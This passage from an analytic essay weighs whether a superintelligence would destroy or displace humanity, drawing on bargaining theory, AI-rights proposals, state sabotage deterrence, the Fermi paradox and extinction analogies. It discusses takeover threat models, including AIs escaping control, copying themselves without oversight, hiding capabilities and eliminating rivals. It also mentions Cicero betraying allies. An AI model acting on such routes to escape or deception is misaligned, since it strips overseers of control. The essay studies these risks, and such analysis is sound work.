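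Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But valuable trading partners aren't always safe. Salib and Goldstein also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized rich merchants' assets even though this badly damaged the country's trade. The Inquisition got the money, while the country as a whole bore most of the loss.

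### When people's work is worth less than it costs

The main objection is that trade protects the weaker side only while its work is worth more than the resources it uses. Salib and Goldstein raise this objection themselves. They agree that AIs will probably become better than people at every job, but argue that AIs might still want to hire people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Economists call this the accountant's comparative advantage. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use more of its computing power for mathematics.

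Whether an AI would gain by employing people depends on what it is short of. Humanity uses about 2,500 watts of power per person. If a robot could do a maintenance worker's job with 500 watts, an AI that was short of energy could save 2,000 watts by replacing the worker and taking the energy the worker used. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". But people don't need computer chips to live. If the AI had plenty of energy but too few chips, and the robot needed a chip to control it, hiring the worker instead would free that chip for mathematics.

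Comparative advantage also doesn't show that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking what they own. The lawyer does better to hire the accountant than to do her own taxes, but she might gain even more by taking his house if the law didn't restrain her. An AI past the threshold might have no such restraint.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep some useful abilities for longer than expected, perhaps including delicate manual work. A more powerful AI might also solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. This would help, but the Earth could still take only so much waste heat, so a growing machine economy might still compete with people for the planet.

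They also argue that granting these rights would make little difference in the cases where trade can't protect people. An AI that is too weak to threaten anyone would probably remain harmless even if it had a bank account. If an AI is so strong that it has nothing to lose from a war and nothing to gain from trade, they write, "We are dead either way." For AIs in between, they think war is almost certain without the rights, so at worst the rights would delay it.

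That last step depends on whether the game describes the situation accurately. If people could have kept an AI under control without giving it rights, letting it become rich might help it escape. A delay also helps whichever side is growing faster, which is the AI in the two-year example. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their capabilities secret. They would also make the rights depend on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to people. These limits would slow the shift in power more than trade would, but only if people remained strong enough to enforce them.

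### Sabotage between states

Governments racing to build a superintelligence may also be unable to trust each other's promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to them and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state succeeds. A country close to a decisive strategic advantage could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could make it keep the promise afterward, so its rivals might prefer to attack before it gained that advantage.

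Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this fear could keep the peace. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, a rival that noticed would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centers. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

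One objection to deterring bids for AI dominance with threats of sabotage is that a state would have to recognize a bid before it succeeded. This is harder than detecting a nuclear attack because progress in software isn't visible from outside a data center. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90 percent of those but also wrongly suspect 10 percent of the others. They would suspect 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects, so if every suspected project were sabotaged, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit ordinary projects. Each attack might also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

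Sabotage may also do less lasting damage to AI than to other weapons programs. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, the target was at a single site. A country can keep copies of its AI in many places and hide its most important work. The threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to do both, which would make their rivals even less certain of what they have.

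Still, sabotage could be useful even if it didn't stop a project permanently. If it made the AI improve gradually rather than suddenly, the rivals would have more time to bargain. The leader could also reassure them by giving them copies of its AI, much as European powers allowed each other compensating gains. That might prevent a war between states, but more of them would then have a dangerous machine.

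### Would the first superintelligence prevent a second?

A second superintelligence might never appear, even if the first did nothing to stop it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the first AI to match human abilities might attract so much investment that nobody would build another. Millions of copies of it could exist, but they would act like a single agent if they had the same goals and could coordinate.

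If people started to build a second superintelligence, the first would have a strong reason to stop them, because the second might soon be its equal. Powell points out that states may go to war if they expect deterring a threat forever to take more resources than eliminating it. Suppose that guarding against a second superintelligence would take 1 percent of the first one's resources every year, while permanently preventing anyone from building it would take 15 percent of one year's resources. After 15 years, prevention would have taken fewer resources in total, and a machine might plan for millions of years. It might prevent construction by controlling people's factories rather than killing people, but only if it trusted its controls to last.

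The same fear might make an AI reluctant to improve itself. Peter Salib has argued elsewhere that AIs with goals of their own would have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly. If an AI couldn't be sure that its successor would share its goals, the successor could be as dangerous to it as a competitor's machine. This reluctance would slow an intelligence explosion, at least until AIs learned to check one another's goals.

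Two superintelligences that arose at about the same time would have the usual reason to settle, since a war would waste resources. They might also be able to make binding promises. For example, they could build a new machine together, give it a goal that combined their own, and gradually hand over their factories to it. Each would need to verify that the new machine had the agreed goal, which people can't yet do reliably with the AIs they build. Skill at negotiation wouldn't be enough, because an AI can be good at making agreements and still break them. In 2022, Meta published results from Cicero, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Cicero persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then broke them. Diplomacy often rewards betrayal, so this is weak evidence about how AIs would behave elsewhere.

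## What the silence of the sky shows

If superior intelligences usually destroy or replace their rivals, one that arose long before humans has had plenty of time to do so here. Nobody has found any sign of one. This absence is the only evidence available on how older intelligences behave, and people disagree about what it shows. Some think a hostile intelligence may have wiped out the galaxy's other civilizations, while others think there were never any others.

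### Self-replicating probes and the Hart–Tipler argument

A self-replicating probe might reach a star, mine an asteroid, build two copies of itself and send them on to other stars. If every probe did this, the 38th generation would number about 275 billion, roughly as many as there are stars in the Milky Way. The makers would have to build only the first probe. People also call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how a machine could reproduce.

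Because the probes multiply so quickly, the time they need to fill the galaxy depends mainly on how fast they travel.

| Speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years without stopping |
|---|---|
| 17 kilometers a second (Voyager 1) | 1.8 billion years |
| 1 percent of the speed of light | 10 million years |
| 10 percent of the speed of light | 1 million years |
| Close to the speed of light | 100,000 years |

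Stopping to build copies would lengthen the journey, but not by enough to matter. Suppose each probe travels 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 100 years, and then spends 500 years building copies. The probes would advance 10 light-years every 600 years and cross the galaxy in 6 million years.

In 1975, Michael Hart argued that the galaxy contains no other civilizations because there are no aliens on Earth, an absence he called "Fact A". As Gizmodo recounts, he calculated that a wave of colonists in ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if each colony paused to establish itself. Tipler's 1980 paper, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, replaced the living colonists with machines that could make anything, including themselves, if they had the materials and a program. According to Universe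 Today, he thought a species with such machines would have explored the Milky Way within about 300 million years.

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, puts the time needed to colonize the galaxy at between 1 million and 100 million years. He cites calculations that Earth-like planets began forming more than 9 billion years ago and that the typical one is 1.9 billion years older than the Earth. A civilization with that head start would have had 19 times as long as it needed to colonize the galaxy, even if colonization took 100 million years.

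One reply is that settlement might spread unevenly. If ships have a limited range and some colonies never send out their own, expansion can stop in places and leave large empty regions, and the Earth may lie in one of them. This explanation works better for living settlers than for machines. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that settlers may pass over unpleasant worlds, whereas a machine that needs only raw materials has less reason to do so.

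Other replies depend on what civilizations choose. They may not want to expand, or they may think self-replicating probes too dangerous to build, as Sagan and Newman did. But suppose 1,000 civilizations arose early enough to reach Earth, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of never launching a probe. The chance that none launched one would be about 1 in 23,000. Ćirković therefore prefers explanations that need only a few independent causes over those in which every civilization happens to make the same choice, which need a separate cause for each civilization.

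It is also unclear how much Fact A establishes. Nobody has obviously colonized the Earth, but a small machine could sit unnoticed among the asteroids, and Ćirković concedes that believing the Solar System contains no such machines is "still an act of faith". *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* suggests that if knowledge is the only thing worth carrying between stars, self-replicating machines might build only more probes and libraries. The Hart–Tipler argument, though strong against visitors who consume the resources they find, is therefore much weaker against those who only observe.

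### Lethal probes

In Fred Saberhagen's *Berserker* stories, which first appeared in 1963, self-replicating war machines roam the galaxy and destroy all life. In a 1983 review, Brin seriously considered such machines as an explanation of the silence. They could spread everywhere and kill each new species soon after it discovered radio, even if their makers had died long ago. Brin also describes a version by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in which a paranoid species acts on the same reasoning as Harrison's argument from prudence and fills the galaxy with probes that wait for new radio signals and bomb the source.

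The hypothesis needs only one culprit, which gives it an advantage over theories in which every civilization destroys itself. Brin concluded that only two of the ideas he had surveyed, deadly probes and ecological holocaust, fitted the observations without needing many species to behave alike. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quotes him as calling both "depressing to consider". In an ecological holocaust, a species spreads from star to star, ruins each planet it settles and leaves a region where intelligence takes tens of millions of years to evolve again.

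People sometimes confuse lethal probes with the dark forest hypothesis. In the dark forest, many civilizations are alive and hiding, whereas lethal probes may have left no civilizations, only the machines. The dark forest also requires almost every civilization to be cautious, while a single careless or frightened maker would be enough to produce the probes.

The Earth's survival is evidence against probes that sterilize every planet with life. Life has existed here for more than three billion years, and for over two billion it has kept oxygen in the air, which a distant astronomer could detect. If such probes could cross the galaxy in 100 million years, they would have reached Earth long ago, unless somebody launched them very recently.

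Probes that attack only radio users are harder to rule out, because humans have been broadcasting for little more than a century. A radio signal takes d years to reach a probe d light-years away, and a probe flying at a tenth of the speed of light takes another 10d years to arrive. A probe within about 9 light-years could have struck by now, but one 100 light-years away would need 1,100 years. Probes that far apart would do a poor job of silencing a galaxy, because species could settle space before the probes arrived. Korhonen expects humans to have permanent settlements in space within 200 years, and other species might be as quick. The more reliably the probes killed other species, the more surprising it would be that Earth has survived.

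*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013), a poster for a Royal Astronomical Society meeting, applied game theory to the deadly-probes scenario. According to popular accounts, it also found that probes able to destroy civilizations elsewhere would very likely have reached and destroyed humanity already, even if they replicated slowly. The result is plausible because it agrees with the crossing times above, but a conference poster is weak evidence for a claim that people repeat so often.

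Our survival is also weaker evidence against hostile probes than it seems. No civilization can observe its own extermination, so even if probes had destroyed almost all of them, the few left would still observe that they had survived.

The economist Robin Hanson asks why probes that visit a star to destroy its inhabitants would not also colonize it. Colonizing would give them material for more probes and keep the star from competitors, and it would carry little risk if they could conceal where they came from. But machines that colonized most stars would probably change how the stars or their planets looked, and astronomers see nothing like that. Such probes could therefore explain the silence only if they destroyed other species but used few resources themselves.

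A frightened civilization might design its killer probes to limit their number in each star system, so that they didn't threaten it or attract somebody stronger. That limit would have to survive billions of years of copying. A probe that lost it through a copying error would leave more descendants than those that kept it, and visible colonizers would gradually replace the hidden ones.

### Probes that hunt other probes

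Copying errors might instead keep the number of probes down. After enough errors, a probe might stop recognizing the others as its own kind and start treating them as raw material. Duncan Forgan tested in 2019 whether such predators could explain why nobody sees any probes. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe predators and prey:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

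Here x is the number of original probes, y is the number of predators, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those numbers are changing. The original probes multiply at a rate α and lose members in proportion to how often they meet predators (βxy). The predators gain from those meetings (δxy) and break down at a rate γ. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. Predators multiply until prey are scarce, then die off, and the prey recover. Forgan included the movement of probes between stars and found that predators didn't reduce the number of probes enough to explain the silence.

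Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that the predators in these equations starve when they run out of prey, like foxes without rabbits. A probe that learns to eat other probes can presumably still eat asteroids. They add two terms:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

A is the rate at which predators multiply using ordinary materials, and B is the small rate at which original probes mutate into predators. In one example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, A is 0.95 and B is 0.01. The growth rate of the original probes is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.5y, which is negative when y, the number of predators, is above 1.98. The predators grow at a rate of at least 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75, even with nothing to hunt, so they soon pass that number and keep growing, and the original probes die out. The total doesn't fall for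 long, because the predators spread through the galaxy almost as fast as the original probes would have.

The outcome differs only if the predators can't live on ordinary materials, so that A is 0. The two populations may then cycle, or settle at fixed numbers if the predators break down easily. Chen and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants the probes to spread not to program them to stop gathering material once they can no longer recognize their own kind, though doing so seems sensible. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that a single error will produce a predator that eats only other probes, the only kind that could stop the spread. Someone who feared runaway spread might prefer to link them.

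These equations leave out distance and treat all the probes as one well-mixed population, but the conclusion probably doesn't depend on that. Anything that destroys a rival and can survive without it will tend to take over the resources the rival was using, so an observer would still see those resources in use.

### Superintelligence as the Great Filter

Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to turn into life that spreads between the stars. That process has many steps, including the origin of life, the evolution of complex cells and intelligence, and survival long enough to build starships. At least one step must be extremely unlikely, or another civilization would have reached Earth. Humanity has already been lucky if that step is in the past. If it is still ahead, something stops nearly every civilization at about this stage, and humanity's prospects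 are poor.

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that the filter is artificial intelligence. Software can advance much faster than a species can settle other planets, so in his view civilizations tend to build a superintelligence while a single disaster can still kill them all. He suggested that technological civilizations typically last less than 200 years, which would explain the lack of radio signals. If a civilization arises in the galaxy every 100 years and each lasts 200, only about two exist at any time, compared with 100,000 if each lasted 10 million years.

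A superintelligence that killed its makers to get more resources could go on to other stars, and it would be better suited to space travel than they were. If it doubled its energy use every year from humanity's present level, it would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 years. Such a machine ought to be easier to see than the civilization it destroyed. Yet Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of about 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight.

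Silence is therefore poor evidence that superintelligence usually destroys its makers. If anything, it counts against the idea that many civilizations have produced machines with unlimited appetites. Several things could reconcile the two:

- **The machine perishes.** An AI might kill its makers before it can maintain its own power stations, which RAND identified as a serious obstacle for current systems. It might also destroy itself in a war against them or against other AIs.
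- **The machine has no use for other stars.** Its goal might be local and easily satisfied, such as Bostrom's example of counting the sand on Boracay.
- **The machine decides against expansion.** According to Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations may delegate their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in settling the galaxy if the motive were prestige or romance.
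- **The machine expands quietly.** Ivliev himself thinks this is what a successful AI would do.

Each of these could happen once, but they would have to happen almost every time to explain the silence in a galaxy with many civilizations. If 1,000 civilizations had built a superintelligence early enough, the chance of each one producing a superintelligence that visibly expanded would have to be below about 1 in 1,400 to give at least even odds of seeing none. Popov's suggestion is also weak because a machine built to make paperclips would not expand to other stars for the romance of it.

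Ivliev estimates what quiet expansion would require. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometer of solar panels near the Earth's orbit could collect within hours. About 10,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each star in 10,000 years. If each probe built only two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years. They could study planets and store archives without using a noticeable share of any star's light.

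Because quiet expansion takes so few resources and is so useful, Ivliev thinks any ancient civilization with self-sustaining industry in space would have done it, and its probes should be in or near the Solar System. Since nobody has found one, he concludes that such civilizations probably never arose within reach, and he places the filter before civilizations develop such industry. But the quieter the probes are, the less we can infer from not finding them. People could easily have overlooked a dormant 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt, and few have looked for one.

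### Grabby aliens

A civilization could also keep rivals from appearing by occupying the space where they would have arisen. It would not need to attack them, fear them or have a badly chosen goal. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. In the model, species like humans cannot arise independently inside their borders.

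The evidence for the model comes from when humans appeared. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. Biologists use the same formula for cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell. With six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long would be a million times as likely to produce intelligence.

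Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the Earth's history. If the steps are all hard, they should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's habitable life of about 5.4 billion years, with a similar gap left at the end. The Earth should remain habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, which would imply about four steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which would imply about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle estimate.

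Humans seem to have appeared unusually early. Some stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. If life must pass six hard steps to become advanced, humans would be in roughly the earliest tenth of all advanced life, even if no planet could stay habitable for more than 10 billion years. If planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, humans would be in the earliest 1 percent.

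Grabby civilizations would explain this. If they will soon fill the universe, no other civilization can evolve later on the long-lived planets, so any that evolves independently does so early. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They also estimate that humans or their descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

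One possible explanation for the empty sky is that civilizations expand very fast. If a civilization a billion light-years away spread at half the speed of light, people here could watch it coming for a billion years (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At 90 percent of the speed of light, they could watch it for only about 110 million years. Most places from which anyone could see a fast expander would already be inside its territory, so the remaining observers would usually see nothing.

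The model doesn't cover what happens when two grabby civilizations meet. They might fight or keep a peaceful border. The model therefore supports the claim that an early leader can prevent others from arising, but not the claim that equals destroy each other.

The case depends heavily on the hard steps, which Kipping notes other researchers have forcefully challenged. If intelligence needs only one or two such steps and planets around small stars are mostly uninhabitable, humans aren't especially early, and no deadline is needed to explain their timing. The model also implies that if quiet civilizations last a million years on average, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 can ever turn grabby for the Milky Way to have contained even one other civilization. Humanity's own chances of spreading to the stars would be just as low.

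### Expansion between galaxies

Kipping leaves out the hard steps and asks only how rare aggressive expanders must be. In his model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of producing an "infection", which spreads outward and leaves no room for new observers. If expansion began 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and moved at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced an infection. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

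The share of space filled by expanding civilizations is f = 1 − e^(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which these civilizations arise and k depends on how fast they spread and how long they have had to do so. A tenfold increase in λ is enough to take space from half full to 99.9 percent full. Expanding civilizations are therefore either very rare or have already filled nearly all of space. An untouched Earth looks very hard to reconcile with a galaxy that has had several aggressive civilizations.

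But the same problem arises as with lethal probes. In an infinite universe that was 99.9 percent full, every new species would still arise in the remaining 0.1 percent and see an empty sky. Philosophers disagree about what to infer from a fact that every observer would notice. On one view, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Their presence in an empty region then gives little reason to prefer one value of λ to another, because observers are in empty regions whatever the value.

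On a competing view, people should favor possible universes that contain more observers. If life arises more often where infections do, the number of observers is proportional to λ times the share of space that is still empty, or λe^(−kλ). The number is small when λ is tiny, because few civilizations arise, and when λ is large, because they have little space left. It is greatest when kλ is 1, which would make the universe about 63 percent full. That figure is fairly close to the estimate for grabby aliens, but Kipping calls it only a heuristic and notes that nobody has a definitive theory of how to reason about such things.

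### Perhaps nobody else is there

Sandberg and colleagues argue that people expect other civilizations because they misuse averages. In their example, the chance of intelligence arising at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which would make an empty galaxy almost impossible. But if each factor could lie anywhere in that range, a few may well be tiny, and the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21 percent.

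The number of civilizations in the galaxy is hard to estimate because the volume of material in which life could have begun is uncertain by a factor of at least 10²⁰, and the rate of the chemical steps is even more uncertain. Using ranges they consider realistic, Sandberg and colleagues find an average of 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32, because a few very optimistic possibilities raise the average. The same ranges give a 52 percent chance that humans are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 percent chance that they are alone in the observable universe, before taking any observations of the sky into account.

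What people have seen then changes these chances by very different amounts.

| Evidence | Chance of being alone in the galaxy | Chance of being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxies with most of their starlight in use | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

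People have learned almost nothing so far from the lack of radio signals that gives the "silence" its name. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence, though it would be weaker if civilizations usually stayed at home.

The same calculation tests the claim that something kills civilizations. Evidence that lowers the expected number of civilizations mostly lowers the estimates of the factors that were most uncertain. In the case of settlement, the median fraction of suitable planets that develop life falls from 0.64 to about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years. Silence is thus only very weak evidence that civilizations die young, whether by superintelligence, war or lethal probes. This result depends on the origin of life being so uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues say it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about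 the steps that led to humanity to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

### What could tell the explanations apart

Most of the surviving explanations predict nearly the same sky, so observing it does little to distinguish between them. Suppose someone initially gives a 69 percent chance to a galaxy full of open, expanding civilizations, 30 percent to an empty one and 1 percent to lethal probes. An empty galaxy is certain to look silent. Suppose also that the crowded one has a 0.1 percent chance of looking silent, and that lethal probes have a 50 percent chance of leaving humans alive in a silent galaxy. After observing the silence, this person should give the crowded galaxy about 0.2 percent, the empty one 98 percent and the probes 1.6 percent. The probes remain far less likely than the empty galaxy mostly because they seemed unlikely to begin with.

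Other discoveries would be more informative.

| Explanation | Why the Earth is still here | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence hardly ever arises | There is nobody to harm it | Many Earth-like planets with no trace of life |
| The dark forest | Nobody has noticed it, or a weapon is on its way | Signals that stop abruptly soon after they begin |
| Lethal probes | They missed it or haven't arrived | A weapon found near another star, or ruins on several planets |
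| Superintelligences that kill their makers and perish | None arose here before | Ruined worlds with dead machines |
| Quiet machines | They have no wish to disturb it | A small probe in the Solar System |
| Grabby aliens | They are still too far away | Large regions of altered galaxies |

Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could now search the sky for long circular arcs, which should mark the borders of grabby civilizations' territories. People may have overlooked these borders if the changes that the civilizations make are subtle.

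The silence also offers little reassurance about building a superintelligence. It suggests that few visible expanders have arisen within reach, but that could be because almost no civilization ever built a superintelligence. Finding many civilizations that had built one and lived well alongside it would be reassuring, but none have been found so far.

The most useful evidence might be microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth. Finding them would show that life begins easily, which would greatly reduce the largest uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation. The silence would then need a cause at some later step. That step might still be one that humans have already passed, such as the evolution of complex cells, but the chance that something destroys civilizations like humanity's would be considerably higher.

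## What extinctions and conquests on Earth show

More capable groups have often met less capable ones on Earth, though no one has observed such a meeting between civilizations in space. People who expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity often point to what humans did to other species, or what Europeans did to the peoples they conquered. The strength of these comparisons depends on what happened to the weaker side and whether greater intelligence caused it.

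### The second species argument and the gorilla problem

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, sets out what he calls the second species argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people.) Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them organize complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo argues that AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that keep people in control, and that if the AIs don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He divides the argument into four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

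Stuart Russell calls a similar worry the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas shared a common ancestor about 10 million years ago, and what happens to gorillas now depends almost entirely on humans. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He asks how people could keep power forever over machines far more powerful than themselves.

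Both arguments are about control rather than killing. A few hundred thousand gorillas survive, although hunting, disease and forest loss have left both gorilla species critically endangered. Humans could exterminate them but haven't. The comparison therefore supports the premise that a leader can become too powerful for its rivals to resist, but gives much less support to the premise that the leader has a reason to destroy them.

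Humans' power may come more from shared knowledge than from intelligence, as the research group AI Impacts suggests. It notes that a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. A person alone in a forest without tools is little danger to a gorilla. But this doesn't make AI much safer, because AIs can already learn from most of what people have written, and can copy what they learn to one another far faster than people can teach it.

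AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's short version of the argument: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Chimpanzees didn't invent humans and had no chance to decide what humans would want, but people have some influence over the machines they build. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of losing control without a concerted effort to prevent it.

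### Competition without fighting

In what ecologists call competitive exclusion, one species displaces another because two species that depend on exactly the same limited resources can't coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s, the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in the same tubes with the same food. One always died out, though each did well alone.

A pair of equations describes this kind of competition:

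dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and r₁ and r₂ are how fast they grow when there is plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are how many members of each species the environment could support if that species lived there alone. α is how much room one member of the second species takes from the first, compared with one member of the first species, and β is the same measure for the first species' effect on the second.

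Suppose the environment could support 1,000 of the first species or 800 of the second, and both need exactly the same things, so that α and β are both 1. When there are 1,000 of the first species, the expression in brackets for a few members of the second is 1 − 1,000/800, or −0.25, so they die out. When there are 800 of the second, the expression for a few members of the first is 1 − 800/1,000, or 0.2, so they multiply. The first species therefore replaces the second even if it starts with far fewer members.

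If the two species' needs overlap only partly, so that α and β are both 0.5, each can grow from small numbers while the other is at its maximum. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* gives this as the condition for coexistence. The populations then settle at 800 and 400.

Partial overlap doesn't always protect the weaker species. If the first species finds a way to support more of its own members, so that K₁ rises from 1,000 to above 1,600, the second dies out even though α and β are still 0.5. A growing machine economy might do this to people. Machines don't eat, so they overlap with humans less than two kinds of *Paramecium* overlap with each other, but they could still use enough land and energy to drive humans extinct. The equations leave out choice. A machine that noticed the problem could stop growing if it chose to. Some researchers already use models of this general kind to study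 AI. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), for example, derives three indicators of risk from ecological models.

### The Neanderthals

Mark Bailey, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, has applied the second species argument to the Neanderthals. Al-Sibai quotes him in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying "Great Filter"* as calling the potential outcomes "grim", given what happened when modern humans and Neanderthals coexisted.

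The timing suggests that modern humans were involved in the Neanderthals' disappearance. Neanderthals had lived in Eurasia since about 400,000 years ago. Modern humans spread across it by around 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) lists four kinds of explanation, which can all be partly true: the size and structure of Neanderthal populations, changes in their environment, competition with modern humans, and interbreeding.

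*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) notes that nobody has substantiated proposals of direct confrontation between modern humans and Neanderthals, although the presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best places. It also finds that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed the same or grew while their numbers fell, so a simple loss of habitat doesn't explain the decline. They may have been stuck in scattered groups that couldn't move somewhere better or exchange members.

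There were never many Neanderthals. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) compares estimates ranging from 5,000 to 150,000 across Europe. Even the highest is only the population of a small city. Groups that small can die out through inbreeding, a shortage of mates or a few bad winters, and some researchers think these causes are enough to explain the extinction.

Interbreeding could also have made Neanderthals disappear as a separate group. If 1 percent of the parents in each generation were newcomers, the original ancestry would fall to about 5 percent after 300 generations, or roughly 7,500 years, without anyone being killed. Interbreeding was probably only part of the cause, though. People with ancestry from outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and people in Africa usually get less. If modern humans had merged with a Neanderthal population a tenth the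 size of their own, their descendants would have started with about 9 percent, although natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA and migration may have diluted the rest. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* (2025) reports that the geneticist Svante Pääbo's team found that Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, lies outside the range seen in living people.

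Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made good tools and used fire. Researchers still disagree about whether modern humans were more intelligent, and larger, better-connected populations might have given modern humans enough of an advantage. The Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore weak evidence about the role of intelligence, though it is decent evidence that a newcomer can replace a similar species without planning to.

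### Large mammals

The loss of large mammals is a better example of a more capable species destroying others. Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing over a tonne that were alive about 50,000 years ago, only 11 are left. Among genera (groups of related species) of animals weighing more than 44 kilograms, Australia lost about 88 percent, South America 83 percent, North America 72 percent, Eurasia 36 percent and Africa 18 percent. The losses were greatest where humans arrived late. Africa's animals may have done better because they had evolved alongside human hunters.

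Scientists still argue about how much of this was due to the climate, which was changing quickly when many of the North American species died out. But most of those species had survived similar changes earlier, when there were no people in the Americas. Humans certainly caused some later extinctions. In 1741 Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, and hunters had killed the last of them by about 1768.

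Hunters could exterminate a species without noticing. Suppose a herd can grow by at most 5 percent a year and people kill 5.5 percent. It shrinks by about 0.5 percent a year, or 14 percent over thirty years, which an observer could easily attribute to bad luck. After about 920 years, 99 percent of the animals are gone, even though the hunters wanted food and had no reason to want the species to die out.

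Human abilities probably decided the outcome here, since mammoths had no defense against spears, fire and planned hunts. But the victims also bred slowly. People have tried much harder to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, with little success. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. (They have also eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease.) So being far more intelligent than something and wanting it gone isn't enough to eradicate it. Unfortunately, humans breed slowly, as mammoths did, although there are far more humans than there ever were mammoths.

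### European conquest

The geographer Jared Diamond has warned against broadcasting to aliens. In a passage quoted by Naudé, he writes that they might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us", as people have done to unfamiliar humans and apes.

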